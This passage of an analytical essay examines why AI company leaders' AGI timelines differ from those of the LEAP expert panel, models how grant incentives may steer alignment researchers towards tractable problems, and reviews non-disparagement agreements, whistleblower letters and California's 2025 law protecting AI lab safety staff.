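The heads of the leading AI companies have publicly given much earlier dates, as Murphy and colleagues show. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI before Donald Trump's second term ends in January 2029. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it might take five to ten years.

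Part of the gap comes from different definitions of AGI. To count as AGI in LEAP's 2026 survey, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Most of the panel must also agree that it has done so. A company leader can use a looser definition and doesn't need a panel to agree that a system meets it.

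The rest of the gap has several possible explanations. An early date may help a company attract investors and staff, which is the motive behind partisan advice. A bold prediction also attracts attention. But company leaders have seen models that outsiders haven't, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to run a company that is trying to build it. All of these would make leaders' forecasts earlier than other people's, so we can't tell from the size of the gap which of them explain it.

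The panel itself may be too cautious. An academic who predicts AGI within three years risks looking gullible, while one who predicts it in 25 years will probably have retired before the forecast can be proved wrong. The XPT's participants underestimated AI progress, and LEAP's may have done so too. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a skilled person up to 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the research organisation METR reported a model that had reached 3.1 hours. These errors could still be honest, since a single surprise about the pace of AI would make all the forecasters wrong in the same direction.

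LEAP's industry experts differed little from its academics and policy researchers in how fast they expected AI to progress, and the differences were seldom statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the idea that working in the AI industry leads people to predict early dates, whether because of money, inside knowledge or prior belief. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for one of five leading AI companies, and employees of leading laboratories were less likely to take part, making up 18% of the people invited but 8% of respondents. Engineers who answer without their names attached also have less to gain from a bold forecast than a chief executive speaking publicly.

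### Does funding steer safety researchers towards easy problems?

Researchers also reveal what they believe through the problems they choose. John Wentworth studies alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In a widely discussed post of December 2024, he argued that most researchers in his field work on problems where they can make visible progress and avoid those that will decide whether very capable AI is safe. He compared the field to a man who searches for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Newcomers then learn from what the field already does.

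Wentworth's explanation is more about the difficulty of the important problems than about reputation, but grants and jobs could have the same effect. Suppose half of researchers are able, and a funder reviews each researcher after a year. On a tractable problem, able researchers succeed 90% of the time and others 70%. On a hard problem, able researchers succeed 10% of the time and others 2%.

| Problem | Chance of success | Reputation after success | Reputation after failure |
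|---|---|---|---|
| Tractable | 80% | 56% | 25% |
| Hard | 6% | 83% | 48% |

A researcher's reputation averages 50% whichever problem she chooses. But if the funder renews grants only for researchers with a reputation of at least 50%, she has an 80% chance of keeping hers with the tractable problem and a 6% chance with the hard one. She will choose the tractable problem even if she and the funder both think the hard one matters more. Lowering the cut-off to 45% would reverse her choice, because failing at a hard problem is weak evidence about ability and she would keep her grant whatever happened. Short grants and the funder's cut-off create this incentive even if nobody misjudges her.

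Researchers who study today's AI systems have good replies to Wentworth. If the first dangerous systems resemble current ones, the tractable work is also the work that's needed. Researchers can also find their mistakes by experimenting on real models, while someone working on a theory of much more advanced AI may spend years on a mistake. Some hope to make the next generation of systems safe enough to help with the harder problems. Wentworth doubts this plan, but a researcher who believes in it has a sincere reason to choose tractable work. Her choice would look the same if she were only protecting her career.

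Some evidence also suggests that the field rewards original disagreement. Two of the people whom Clarke's respondents relied on most, Cotra and Kokotajlo, disagreed by a decade or more about when AGI would arrive. Another, Yudkowsky, is known for arguing that nearly all alignment research is inadequate. Wentworth's attack on the field's priorities attracted readers. The LEAP panel asks its members to recommend two people they expect to disagree with, as well as two they expect to agree with.

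A list of admired dissenters leaves out the people who dissented and were ignored. Starting with an unusual view may be worth the risk for someone with savings or an established name, but not for someone whose grant is about to end. The field may also welcome only some kinds of disagreement. Researchers can build a career in AI safety by arguing that the danger is greater than their colleagues think, or comes from a different source, but if they argue that there is hardly any danger, they imply that their own jobs are unnecessary.

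### What laboratory staff can say

That last pressure has little to do with looking able, and it is stronger for staff at AI companies. Suppose a researcher owns $1 million of her employer's shares and thinks that a public warning from her would reduce their value by 2%. Speaking out would cost her $20,000 even if everybody already knew how able she was. Loyalty to colleagues would also discourage her from speaking out, whatever her reputation. Neither pressure predictably makes stated timelines shorter or longer, since a forecast of very powerful AI may attract both investors and regulators.

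Contracts can also prevent criticism. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo, who had recently left, refused to sign although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI said within days that it had never taken back anyone's shares and would not do so, and it released most former employees from the promise.

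Outsiders can easily mistake silence under such an agreement for support of the company. Before May 2024, counting the former employees who criticised OpenAI would have revealed little about how many had concerns. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to drop such agreements where they cover risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously. Six of them signed anonymously. The signatories also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

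California has since filled part of that gap with a law passed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026. The law bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also give employees a way to report such dangers anonymously inside the company. In May 2025, US senators proposed broader protection for AI workers nationwide.

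These protections cover warnings about particular dangers, but most of what forecasters want to know from laboratory staff is less dramatic. Several members of LEAP skip certain questions because they have inside information, so the panel loses the answers of some of its best-informed members. The California law doesn't help with that, because a company can still keep its research results confidential. It also doesn't protect an employee who says only that her company's timeline is ten years out, or require another laboratory to hire her afterwards.
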